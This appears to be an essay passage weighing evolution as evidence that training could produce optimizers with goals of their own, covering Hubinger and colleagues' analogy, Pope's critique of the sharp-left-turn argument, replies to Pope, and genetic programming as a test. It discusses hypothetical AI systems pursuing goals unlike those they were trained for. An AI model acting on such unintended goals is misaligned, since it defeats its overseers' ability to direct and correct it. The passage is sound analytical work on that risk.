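People who worry about unwanted goals often cite evolution as a search that has already produced optimizers with goals of their own. Evolution selected organisms for passing on their genes, and it produced humans, who plan and often choose not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues use this example but call it only an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, a proof that a search can produce such optimizers.

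Other writers go further and conclude that AI abilities could suddenly take off during training, as human abilities once did. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that the human takeoff had a special cause. Animals learn a lot during their lives, but before human culture, most of that learning was lost when they died, and evolution changed their genes only slightly in each generation. Culture let learning accumulate across generations, which sped up progress enormously. Training a network has no such bottleneck, because each update already preserves what the network has learned.

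Some animals do pass on learned behavior, so the contrast is less sharp than this suggests. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that Pope sets too high a standard. Few historical comparisons would survive if we rejected every case whose mechanism we understood and that mechanism didn't apply directly to AI. That is a fair criticism of ignoring evolution altogether, but a known difference in mechanism is a good reason to give the comparison less weight. Pope's objection is also mainly about how fast abilities grow. Even if it is right, evolution produced planners whose goals differ from what it selected for.

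The comparison can also be too loose to test. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use evolution to argue that AI systems would have preferences very unlike ours, but *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* describes their case as closer to an extended metaphor than to a theory that data could refute.

Genetic programming is a useful test of which similarities to evolution matter for producing goals. It copies evolution's mutation, recombination and selection far more closely than gradient training does, but its control laws have no goals. The flow experiments searched over short formulas, usually under a single operating condition, whereas human ancestors had brains with room for memory and planning and faced varied situations in which planning helped. Training a language model is more like human evolution in these respects, although it makes changes in a less similar way.

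Hubinger and colleagues note that the risk may be lower for networks because gradient training sets every weight directly. Genes specify a brain only indirectly, which pushes evolution toward compact general procedures such as planning. Nobody has measured how much this difference matters.
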